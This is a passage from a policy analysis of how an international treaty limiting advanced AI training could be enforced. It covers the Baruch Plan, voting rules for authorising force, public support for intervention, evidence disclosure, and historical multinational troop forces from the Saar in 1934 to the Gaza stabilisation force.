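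*The Baruch Plan* (1946), reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch also wanted the treaty to fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He opposed a veto because a country that seized one of the plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which he thought left too little time for a long debate. With AI, the time to act could be a few days.

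The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported to Washington. This would have required the United States to give up its bombs before controls were in place, whereas Baruch's plan would have let it keep them until then.

Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates who applauded Baruch privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Time itself objected in *The Inflexibles* that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept punishment, whatever it had signed.

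By December the main dispute was over the veto on punishment. On the 30th the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946). Gromyko objected that the clause on the veto contradicted the Charter and undermined the agreement among the five great powers on which the Security Council depended. He accepted, however, that inspection bodies could take some decisions by majority. On this point he was more flexible than the MIRI draft, under which either the United States or China can stop a challenge inspection. The commission's report also suggested that a grave violation might give rise to a right of self-defence, an argument that Article XII repeats almost 80 years later.

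The vote changed little. The Security Council sent the matter back for more work in March 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That November, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the Assembly agreed to suspend the talks.

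A softer veto clause would probably not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* relates that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko said 40 years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials may also have felt little pressure to compromise, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, although the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated three or four. And if the Soviet Union had signed and then cheated, the ten governments that voted for the report could have stopped it only by going to war.

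### Comparing the decision rules

The table compares three ways of authorising force under a limits agreement. In the first, every member of a council must agree, as on the MIRI draft's Executive Council. In the second, ten votes on a 15-member council are enough, and no member has a veto. In the third, any single party may act, as Article XII allows. The table covers only votes under the agreement, so it leaves out any veto in the Security Council.

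| Violator | Every council member must agree | Ten of 15 votes, no veto | Any single party may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council member | The violator can block action. Abuse is almost impossible, because the target would have to vote for it. | The violator needs five other votes to block. Ten members could combine against a rival. | Nobody can block. A rival could use a weak suspicion as an excuse to attack. |
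| A member's ally | The member that protects the ally can block. Abuse would need that member's consent. | The protector needs five other votes to block. Ten members could punish the ally to weaken its protector. | Nobody can block by voting, though the protector may fight. A rival could attack the ally to weaken the protector. |
| An outsider | Any member can block but may have no reason to. The members could jointly suppress a competitor. | Six members can block. Ten could suppress a competitor. | Nobody can block. Any party could attack for its own ends and claim to be enforcing the agreement. |

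The MIRI draft mixes the first rule with the third. It requires consensus to send unarmed inspectors to a building but lets a single government decide to bomb it. If the United States vetoed an inspection of an ally's data centre, China would have to rely on its own intelligence and choose between doing nothing and taking a protective action. The draft would be safer if it made inspections easier to start than attacks.

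Honest mistakes also block action more often under some voting rules than others. Suppose that each government has a 90% chance of recognising a real violation and voting to act, and judges independently of the others. A two-member council that needs unanimity would then act 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A five-member council would act 59% of the time, and a 15-member council 21%. If the 15-member council needed only ten votes, it would act more than 99% of the time. Admitting more countries to the Executive Council would therefore make it more representative but less able to act, unless it gave up consensus.

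False alarms are the main risk when any state may act alone. If ten states could launch a strike, and each independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one would attack is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". In practice governments share intelligence and often make the same mistake, so requiring several states to agree would reduce the risk less than it would if their errors were independent.

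A council could also let decisions take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. Rulings against members of the World Trade Organization have worked this way since 1995. The losing member cannot veto a ruling alone, because even the winner would have to agree to reject it. Under a limits agreement, inspectors' findings could trigger an inspection or sanctions in the same way. But a determined great power may find another way to obstruct the system. The United States refused to approve new judges for the trade organization's appeals court, which stopped functioning in December 2019.

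### Whether a limits agreement needs force

Most treaties do not rely on armed force. Governments usually comply because they would lose aid, trade or reputation if they broke the treaty, or because other states would stop complying too. The Chemical Weapons Convention refers grave cases to the United Nations and does not authorise its members to attack. A clause that allows air strikes could also deter governments that would otherwise accept inspections.

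Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states which understood the danger of superintelligence would need little enforcement. They believe that a race to build it would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and, in the United States, the end of liberal democracy. A country that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's numerical example, two countries score 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

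These scores determine how much trust each side needs. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The paper reaches the same general conclusion, that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman add that once leaders understood the danger, fear of the conflict that a race would cause "may be enforcement enough".

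However, the result depends on what leaders believe. If a government valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it valued winning above 10, it would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are informed and rational, and say they do not defend this assumption. President Trump's promise to encourage AI shows that one of the two key governments is far from holding the beliefs in their model.

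Scher and colleagues reply that a single defector may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The world has so far survived the few countries that built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, but it might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence. A government or company could build one while sincerely believing the project is safe. The prospect of losing its data centre might still deter a builder that does not believe in the danger.

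Trust also becomes harder as more countries become able to build superintelligence. Suppose 21 other countries could do so, each is 90% likely to hold back, and restraint fails if even one races. The chance that all 21 hold back is 0.9^21, or just under 11%. Given the scores in *The Manhattan Trap*, that is slightly too low for restraint to be the better choice. Only a few countries could try to build superintelligence today, but more could if training became cheaper.

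Even so, the possibility of a lone defector justifies armed intervention abroad in only a few cases. Local police would deal with most companies, and intervention against nuclear-armed great powers is not feasible. The remaining cases are states without nuclear weapons that keep defying inspectors and sanctions, and territories whose governments have lost control. The Security Council is more likely to approve force in these cases than in others, because the United States and China would already have agreed to the limits. But any permanent member could still use its veto to protect an ally.

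## Making that authority accepted

An enforcement force with a lawful order still needs cooperation. Governments must let its aircraft cross their territory, voters must accept the cost, and officials in the target country must decide whether to let it in. They are more likely to cooperate if they think the order is legitimate. Legitimacy is the belief that people ought to obey a body regardless of fear or reward, whereas legality depends on treaties and the UN Charter.

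NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation. *Social Cues* (Chu, 2025) recounts that many governments considered the campaign legitimate even though it was illegal. The UN sanctions on Libya, by contrast, were legally binding but lost the support of African leaders. The Council imposed them in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In June 1998 African leaders announced that they would stop observing the sanctions unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both governments agreed to one that August.

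### Why people accept authority

The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons people accept authority: long tradition, a leader's charisma, and legal rules that bind officials as well as everyone else. A new council for AI would have no tradition and probably no charismatic leader, so it would have to rely on rules. It helps that the MIRI draft's ceilings are fixed numbers that apply to every party. But the United States and China can each block a finding against themselves, so the rules bind them less than they bind others.

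Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment. Residents' views of the authorities depended heavily on whether officials had treated them fairly, let them speak and stayed neutral, even when the outcome went against them. The MIRI draft lets an accused state explain itself, but those judging it may be its rivals, and in an emergency another state can attack before hearing the explanation. Governments may not react as Chicago residents did, but they also complain about biased judges.

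Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, argues that legitimacy can come from participation or from good results. A council with two members would offer other countries almost no participation, so its legitimacy would depend on results. Nobody could observe its main result, a prevented catastrophe, but everyone could see that a halt had delayed products and medicines. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which are benefits that members could see.

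Ian Hurd, an American political scientist, argued in *After Anarchy* (2007) that states obey international rules because of coercion, self-interest or legitimacy, and that the Security Council relies heavily on legitimacy because it has no army. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country, with benefits for those that join and, if necessary, sanctions for holdouts. In Hurd's terms, the benefits appeal to self-interest and the sanctions are coercion. They also expect governments to join once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that such governments would also willingly help enforce the treaty, by military force if necessary. But a government could fear superintelligence and still object to Washington and Beijing policing everyone else.

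Giving other countries a seat would help a little. *A Seat at the Table* (Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse, 2024) estimates that a temporary seat on the Security Council raises approval of the UN by about 4% in the country that holds it. An AI council could rotate seats in the same way, provided the new members had no veto.

### Whether endorsement raises support for force

Political scientists have measured how much an international body's approval changes public opinion, mostly in the United States. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) uses regression analysis to compare the rise in the president's approval rating with and without the Council's support. It covers every dispute between 1945 and 2001 in which the United States and another state threatened or used force. The Council may be more likely to support uses of force that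 would be popular anyway, and the study's statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

Experiments avoid the problem by assigning endorsements at random. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) asked Americans about an imaginary intervention in East Timor. Endorsements persuaded both people who valued the institution and people who lacked confidence in the president. Chu had 1,000 Americans read an invented news story about a massacre, in which NATO and the Security Council each supported or opposed sending American troops. He later ran similar experiments in Japan and Egypt.

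| Endorsement | Whose opinion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, in real disputes (Chapman and Reiter) | Americans | Up to 9 points more approval of the president |
| NATO and the Security Council together (Grieco and colleagues, as Chu reports) | Americans | 24 to 27 points more support for intervention |
| NATO alone, compared with neither (Chu) | Americans | 26.4 points more support |
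| Security Council in addition to NATO (Chu) | Americans | 4.3 points more support, which could be chance |
| Arab League (Chu) | Egyptians | Almost 6 points more support |
| NATO or the Security Council (Chu) | Egyptians | No clear effect |

Researchers disagree about why endorsements work. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that approval from a body with varied members reassures foreigners about an intervening state's intentions. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, who ran survey experiments on the Security Council, put more weight on obligation, arguing that people think their country has promised to contribute once the Council authorises a war. Chu believes people follow the countries they identify with. In his data, telling Americans that the law required the Council's authorisation lowered their support when NATO also opposed the intervention, but made little difference when NATO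 approved.

If Thompson's explanation is right, approval from a council run by the United States and China should be persuasive, because two rivals would rarely agree on a raid that served only one of them. If Chu's is right, it might persuade hardly anyone outside the two countries, and perhaps few Americans. The council's designers could guard against this by also asking the African Union, the Arab League or another regional body to endorse an action. Asking may help even if the request fails. Chu cites an experiment by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda in which Japanese respondents supported an American operation about as much after a Russian and Chinese veto as after the Security Council's approval, and more than when the United States had not sought approval.

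The effects might be smaller for enforcing AI limits. Chu's respondents were deciding whether to rescue civilians, whereas a raid on a data centre has no visible victims to save.

### Support for limits and support for fighting

Many people want AI development to slow down. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Between 45% and 51% wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany (Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*). In the United States, 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed it (The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026). Researchers at AI companies had warned publicly about human extinction just before the poll, which may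 have temporarily raised support for a pause.

These opinions also change with the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. In it, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*), but its question concerned national law.

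Pollsters ask less often about international control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% wanted the United States to coordinate standards with its allies and 26% did not. Coordination among allies would leave out China, whose participation matters most. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. But 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their worry about Chinese leadership that high. Americans may therefore find a multinational partnership less attractive if China has a veto in it.

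No published poll seems to have asked people whether they would support sending troops or aircraft against a country that broke an AI treaty. The closest poll on enforcement concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning these weapons. Afterwards 74% favoured working for such a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents may have imagined enforcement by inspectors and fines rather than military force.

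Past wars suggest that support for fighting would be lower and would depend on the case. In American polls that Chu collected from the time of each crisis, 28% supported intervention in Rwanda in 1994 and 33% in Syria in 2013, both without international backing. Support was 56% for intervention in Libya in 2011, which had international backing, but only 34% for Haiti in 1994, which the Security Council had authorised. In Somalia, support began at 74% in 1992, but President Clinton announced a withdrawal the following year after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu.

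YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 55% of Americans had a favourable view of the UN, but 47% wanted to reduce American military action abroad and only 19% wanted to increase it. Sarah Maxey, a political scientist, finds that the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not destroy Americans' support for humanitarian action. A public that supports a treaty may therefore accept a short raid in which nobody dies and still reject a war, though public support does not show whether soldiers would be willing to serve.

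### The objection to unequal rules

Countries outside the council would compare it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and bars every other member from having them. In return, the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but they still have thousands of warheads.

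India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has always called it discriminatory. Brazil joined but has long declined the IAEA's more intrusive inspections, arguing that the nuclear powers should disarm first. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear power has joined it. Still, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most governments evidently prefer an unfair treaty to having more nuclear-armed neighbours, although their resentment makes the treaty harder to strengthen.

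The MIRI draft avoids the worst of this inequality, since the ceiling on training would bind the United States and China too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan. But a halt preserves some of the leaders' advantages. American companies have already trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and could keep using them, while a newcomer could use at most 10^24. Newcomers could close that tenfold gap in about two years if algorithms kept improving threefold each year (3^2.1 ≈ 10), but the draft also restricts the research that produces such improvements. When a company trained its models would then matter much as the 1967 date does for nuclear weapons.

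Equal access to existing models would answer part of the objection, and many capable ones are already free to download. The unequal power to enforce is harder to address. If Brazil asked for an inspection of an American company, the United States could veto the request, but Brazil would have no vote on inspections of its own companies. The draft would look fairer if neither founding member could veto inspections on its own territory, or if American and Chinese sites were inspected first.

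### Proof that outsiders can check

In 2003 the United States asked the world to accept a war based on secret evidence. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite photographs, recordings of intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied.

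UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the time and could check some of the claims. On 14 February their leader, Hans Blix, told the Council that the movement of munitions in one set of photographs might have been routine. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. The lack of UN approval did not prevent support at home, where about seven in ten Americans backed the war in its first days. But it did lose the invaders help abroad when Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory.

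Disputes about AI would be at least as hard to settle in public, because much of the best evidence is secret or dangerous.

| Evidence | What it could prove | What publishing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | A large computing site exists | Little, if the images are commercial |
| Sales records and chip serial numbers | The owner has undeclared chips | An informant or a smuggling investigation |
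| Intercepted messages and witnesses | What the developers intended | How spies listen, or who talked |
| Training logs | How much computation the run used | Research methods, unless inspectors publish only the total |
| Code and model weights | What the developers built | Enough for others to copy the work |
| A refusal to admit inspectors | The state is obstructing the agreement | Nothing secret |

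Electricity use shows the limits of public evidence. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which outsiders may be able to detect. But the power draw doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only about a tenth as much power, which an ordinary factory could hide.

The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only how much computation was used. But many people would not see why a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's justified an attack, so the accuser would also have to explain the danger.

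Experts from several countries could examine the secret evidence in private and publish their conclusion and any dissent. The accused state should be able to choose one of them, and the others should come from countries with no stake in the case. Inspectors could publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, as soon as they seized it, to show that nobody altered the file later. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the contents, but it couldn't show that the file was genuine when they seized it.

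Such a review could take weeks, far longer than a large cluster needs to reach the ceiling. One solution is to require less proof for steps that are easy to reverse. Inspectors could cut the power on reasonable suspicion and restore it if they were wrong, but an air strike would need the experts' agreement. This works only where inspectors have access to the power supply. For a hidden site in a hostile country, the public would probably have to judge the evidence after the attack.

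### Checks before relying on public acceptance

A designer could begin with an experiment like Chu's, run in the countries that would supply troops and in those most likely to become targets. Respondents would all read about the same violation, but the action taken (an inspection, sanctions, a raid or an air strike) and its endorser would vary. Some should also read that soldiers had died or that the target had retaliated. The survey would have to be large to detect small effects. If support is near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² people in each group. That is about 60 people for a 26-point effect like NATO's and about 1,100 for a 6-point effect like the Arab League's. At the larger size, comparing four endorsers would take around 4,400 people in each country.

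Pollsters should also say in the question what the respondent's country would give up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. A more specific version would ask whether foreign inspectors, and then foreign soldiers, may enter a data centre in the respondent's own country. People who accept raids abroad but refuse them at home support the force only when it acts against others, and some may fear giving any international body such power.

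Officials also need to rehearse presenting evidence to the public. They could prepare two files, one on a simulated violation and one on a false alarm, remove everything they would have to keep secret, and give both to foreign experts and journalists. If these readers could not tell which file described the violation, the public evidence would be too weak to justify force.

A designer should ask governments for commitments that require them to give up money or some control. A parliament that approves funding, allows inspections and grants overflight rights before any crisis gives better evidence of acceptance than a poll. The designer should still check these commitments repeatedly, because a new government may withdraw them.

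## Borrowing troops from member states

Soldiers in a lent force stay in their national armies, which continue to pay and discipline them. One way to raise such a force is to ask for troops after a crisis begins and form a coalition for that mission. The other is a standby scheme, in which governments name units in advance and promise to have them ready by a deadline.

### The Saar force of 1934–35

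The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, assembled a successful coalition for a referendum in the Saar. The peace treaty of 1919 had taken this coal-mining region from Germany and put it under League government for 15 years. On 13 January 1935 its inhabitants were to choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. Germany was by then a Nazi dictatorship, and many feared that violence before the vote would bring in French troops and start a war. The French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, did not want France to act alone and welcomed Britain's offer of soldiers, according to *Policing Saar*, a newspaper report from December 1934.

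On 8 December 1934 the League's Council invited Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden to send troops to the Saar for its plebiscite (Hansard, 1934). A working paper by the United Nations Secretariat put the total at 3,300, including 1,300 Italians and 250 Swedes. Britain sent about 1,500 soldiers and the commander, Major-General John Brind (British Wireless, *British Force of 1500*). That leaves roughly 250 from the Netherlands. By 26 December, 18 days after the invitation, everything but the British armoured cars had arrived (British Official Wireless, *Message of Peace*). The vote was peaceful, more than 90% chose Germany, and the troops went home within weeks.

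The conditions were unusually good. France and Germany both accepted the force and supplied no troops to it. Because Germany expected to win the vote, it had little reason to disrupt it. The League already governed the territory, so the troops did not have to fight their way in. Contributing governments kept paying their soldiers' normal costs, while a fund from France, Germany and the Saar covered the extra cost of transport and service abroad.

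In 1920 the League of Nations Council planned to send about 1,800 soldiers to oversee a referendum in Vilna (now Vilnius), which Poland and Lithuania both claimed. Switzerland refused to let the contingents cross its territory, and the League dropped the referendum before the force left home. An AI enforcement force would also depend on countries along its route that had no part in the dispute.

### The Article 43 negotiations

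The founders of the UN wanted something more reliable than a new appeal for troops in every crisis. Under Article 43 of the Charter, all members promised to make armed forces, assistance and rights of passage available to the Security Council "on its call". Special agreements would set the details, and each country's parliament or government would have to ratify them. Under Article 45, members should also hold air force units "immediately available" for urgent action.

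In February 1946 the Council asked the Military Staff Committee, which consists of senior officers from the five permanent members, to write the first draft. The committee reported on 30 April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces the report's 41 articles. The officers had agreed on 25 of them, including that the force would consist of national units, that the five permanent members would at first supply most of it, and that the soldiers would stay under their own officers and national discipline. The other 16 articles covered most of the difficult questions.

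| Question | Soviet position | Position of other powers |
|---|---|---|
| What each of the five would contribute | Equal numbers of the same kinds of forces, unless the Council allowed an exception | Contributions of comparable overall value, which could differ widely between land, sea and air (the other four) |
| Bases abroad | No duty to provide them | A general guarantee that the force could use members' available bases (Britain, China and the United States); bases named in each agreement (France) |
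| Where troops would wait | In their own country, with an exception for occupied enemy states | Anywhere their government had a legal right to keep them (Britain, China and the United States) |
| When troops would leave | Within 30 to 90 days of finishing, unless the Council decided otherwise | As soon as possible, at a time fixed by the Council (the other four) |

The Soviet demand for equality would have kept the force small. If one of the five permanent members had no aircraft carriers, the others could not contribute any without an exception, which any of the five could veto. But Soviet officials had reason to want equality, because the United States had by far the strongest navy and long-range air force, and its ships and bombers could have dominated an international force under the Western text. They also had cause to fear that Western governments would use the force to justify keeping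 bases near Soviet territory.

In the dispute over withdrawal, the Western text would have let a permanent member keep troops in place by vetoing a decision on when they should leave. The Soviet text would have made the troops leave automatically unless the Council extended their stay, which any permanent member could veto. A limits agreement could adopt the Soviet default for its own force, since the MIRI draft also rules out permanent occupation.

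France and China wanted governments to be able to take their troops back for self-defence or a national emergency. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rejected this. A force enforcing AI limits would face the same problem, because a violation serious enough to need troops might also frighten the countries that had promised them.

The Council then asked how large the force should be. The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, a round-up of several news items, gives the estimates of 30 June 1947. These estimates were officers' provisional views and did not commit governments.

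| Delegation | Army divisions | Aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 | 90 |
| Britain, with China agreeing | 8–12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The United States was proposing some 280,000 ground troops, at about 14,000 soldiers to an American division. The Soviet officers gave no figures that day because they wanted the Council to settle the principles first. By the end of July they had submitted an estimate of 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft, but no battleships or carriers. Their 12 divisions fell within the British range. The four-way disagreement over numbers looks easier to resolve than the disagreement over equal contributions and bases.

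The United States itself planned a modest contribution, with the army offering two divisions and their support, or 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers. Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, who represented the US Army on the committee, explained the reasoning to his chief of staff in a secret memorandum (Ridgway (1947), in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*). He wanted the contingent to be as small as American prestige allowed, because once the Council sent it somewhere, the United States would have to "write it off" for other uses. But he also thought it had to be large enough to have its own senior American general. He warned that a single division might come under a Russian commander who would waste American lives, and that public anger could then force the United States to withdraw, which would wreck the operation.

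The Council could not agree on equal contributions, never discussed the remaining disputed articles, and adjourned on 15 July 1947. The Military Staff Committee kept trying to reconcile the force estimates for another year. On 2 July 1948 its Soviet chairman told the Council that the committee could go no further until the Council settled the principles (Vasiliev (1948), in *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*). The naval historian Eric Grove, quoted by Global Policy Forum, called the committee "a sterile monument". It still exists, but no country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

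A force for AI limits could be much smaller, with about 1,000 response troops on the earlier estimate, so the size of each state's contribution would matter less. The location of its bases would matter more, because a unit that must reach a hidden data centre within a day has to be stationed nearby. China would probably object to an American unit in Japan or the Philippines, as the Soviet Union objected to Western bases in 1947. Neutral countries could host the units instead, if they were willing to become targets.

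### Standby schemes since the 1990s

Later schemes avoided the quarrels of 1947 by requiring less of governments, which promised to keep units ready but could refuse each request to send them. The UN began collecting such promises in the early 1990s. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to enlarge its small mission there to 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had troops on standby for the UN at the time, but all 19 declined to send them, according to Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali.

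Denmark and six other countries responded in 1996 by founding the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). It was meant to offer the UN 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers who had planned and trained together, at 15 to 30 days' notice. In late 2000 it supplied the headquarters and some of the first units for a peacekeeping mission between Ethiopia and Eritrea, where both sides had agreed to a ceasefire. Afterwards it sent only planners and small staffs, mainly to other African missions. By then its members were busy in Afghanistan and Iraq, and they closed the brigade in 2009.

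The European Union has kept battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on call since 2007. Countries take turns providing them for six months, and the troops should begin to arrive within about ten days of a decision to deploy. None has ever been deployed as a battlegroup. EU governments must agree unanimously to a deployment, and the countries whose turn it is have had to pay most of the cost, which gives them a reason to avoid one. In 2008 the UN asked for European troops in eastern Congo, but EU governments could not agree to send any.

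The EU responded by creating a larger pool, the Rapid Deployment Capacity, which it declared operational in 2025. It allows for up to 5,000 troops, drawn from enlarged battlegroups and other units chosen to suit the mission, and includes regular live exercises. These changes should help with training and transport, but deployment still requires unanimity, and each government still decides whether to send its own soldiers.

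African governments planned an African Standby Force of five regional brigades, with about 25,000 personnel in total. It was meant to deploy within 14 days for its most urgent task, stopping a genocide. The African Union declared the force ready in 2016 but has never deployed all of it, and regional organisations have used parts of it on their own authority. In January 2017 the West African regional organisation sent troops into the Gambia after its president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election and refused to leave. He went into exile two days later. The Gambian army was tiny, Senegal surrounds the country on three sides and was eager to act, and the election's winner had asked for help. In 2023 the same organisation threatened to send its standby force against the leaders of a coup in Niger, a much larger country with a more capable army, but did not send it.

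### Why promised troops do not arrive

A government gives up little by promising standby troops until somebody asks for them. Ministers then have to weigh deaths, expense and other uses for the same unit. They may have promised the unit to NATO as well as the EU, or need it at home. In some countries the legislature must also vote. German law, for example, requires the Bundestag's approval for armed missions abroad, although the government can seek it afterwards if there is no time to wait.

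If a mission shuts down a dangerous data centre, every country is safer, but only the countries that sent troops risk casualties and retaliation. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to volunteer.

A planner can partly allow for refusals by collecting more promises than the force needs. Suppose a mission needs five contingents, and only five countries have each promised one. If each country is 80% likely to send its contingent, the chance that all five arrive is 0.8^5, or 33%. If any three of the five were enough, the chance of getting enough would be 94%. Collecting extra promises works only if the units are interchangeable and governments decide independently. In Rwanda, the 19 governments plainly did not decide independently. If they had, and each had been as likely to agree as to refuse, all 19 would have refused only once in 524,288 cases (2^19). They shared a reason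 to stay away, because ten Belgian peacekeepers had been murdered there the month before.

Equipment is another common obstacle. A poor country may have trained infantry but no aircraft to carry them or armoured vehicles to protect them. Someone has to lend the equipment, and the crews have to learn to use it.

### Payment and other motives for contributing

The UN pays contributing governments a flat monthly sum for each peacekeeper, plus separate amounts for equipment. The General Assembly set the rate at $1,448 from July 2022, or about $17,400 a year. This is less than a fifth of the $90,000 or so that each deployed peacekeeper costs the UN once equipment, transport, civilian staff and bases are included. Governments decide how much of the money to pass on to the soldiers. The sum can be several times a soldier's normal pay in a poor country, but it covers a small part of the cost in a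 rich one. The UN often pays late because its members have not paid their dues.

Research suggests that profit is only part of the reason poor countries send peacekeepers. In *Providing Peacekeepers* (2013), Alex Bellamy, Paul Williams and their contributors describe a mixture of motives, including countries' desire for influence at the UN, security in their own region, experience for their armies and a sense of duty. Katharina Coleman and Benjamin Nyblade argued in 2018 that profit explains fewer contributions than critics claim. Marina Henke, who has also studied coalitions outside the UN, finds that a leading state usually recruits partners through its diplomatic connections, often offering aid or political favours in return.

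An AI enforcement force would need well-trained response troops with their own aircraft, and most of the armies that have such units belong to rich countries. The UN rate would not attract these countries, though paying double for 1,000 response troops would cost only about $35 million a year. Their governments would give more weight to the risk of war with the target than to the fee. A leading state would probably have to persuade them, and if the United States recruited the force through its alliances, China would see it as an American force.

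### The stabilisation force for Gaza

On 17 November 2025, after two years of war between Israel and Hamas, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which authorised an International Stabilization Force for Gaza. The force was to help demilitarise Gaza, protect aid deliveries and train a new Palestinian police. An American major general, Jasper Jeffers, commands it under the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up. Voluntary contributions are meant to pay for the force, but the organisers still had to find most of the money when the Council voted (i24NEWS's *US accelerates formation of int'l Gaza force, first troops expected early 2026*).

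American officials named Azerbaijan and Indonesia as the most likely contributors to the international force for Gaza, and Indonesia said it was prepared to send up to 20,000 troops for health and construction work. Deployment could begin as early as January 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. aims for international Gaza force deployment early next year, officials say*. In December 2025, Trump claimed that the force was in some form "already running" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says Gaza stabilization force already running*).

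More than a year after the resolution, Jeffers was still preparing for the first contingent. On 3 December 2026 he announced that up to 500 personnel would go within 60 days to Rafah, in an area under Israeli military control (Khaleej Times, *Multinational peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days*, 2026). Morocco, Kosovo and Albania would supply troops, and the United States would send none into Gaza. By then his team had up to 50 American staff officers and more than 15 from other countries. It had built a supply base and sent instructors to the contributing countries, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*.

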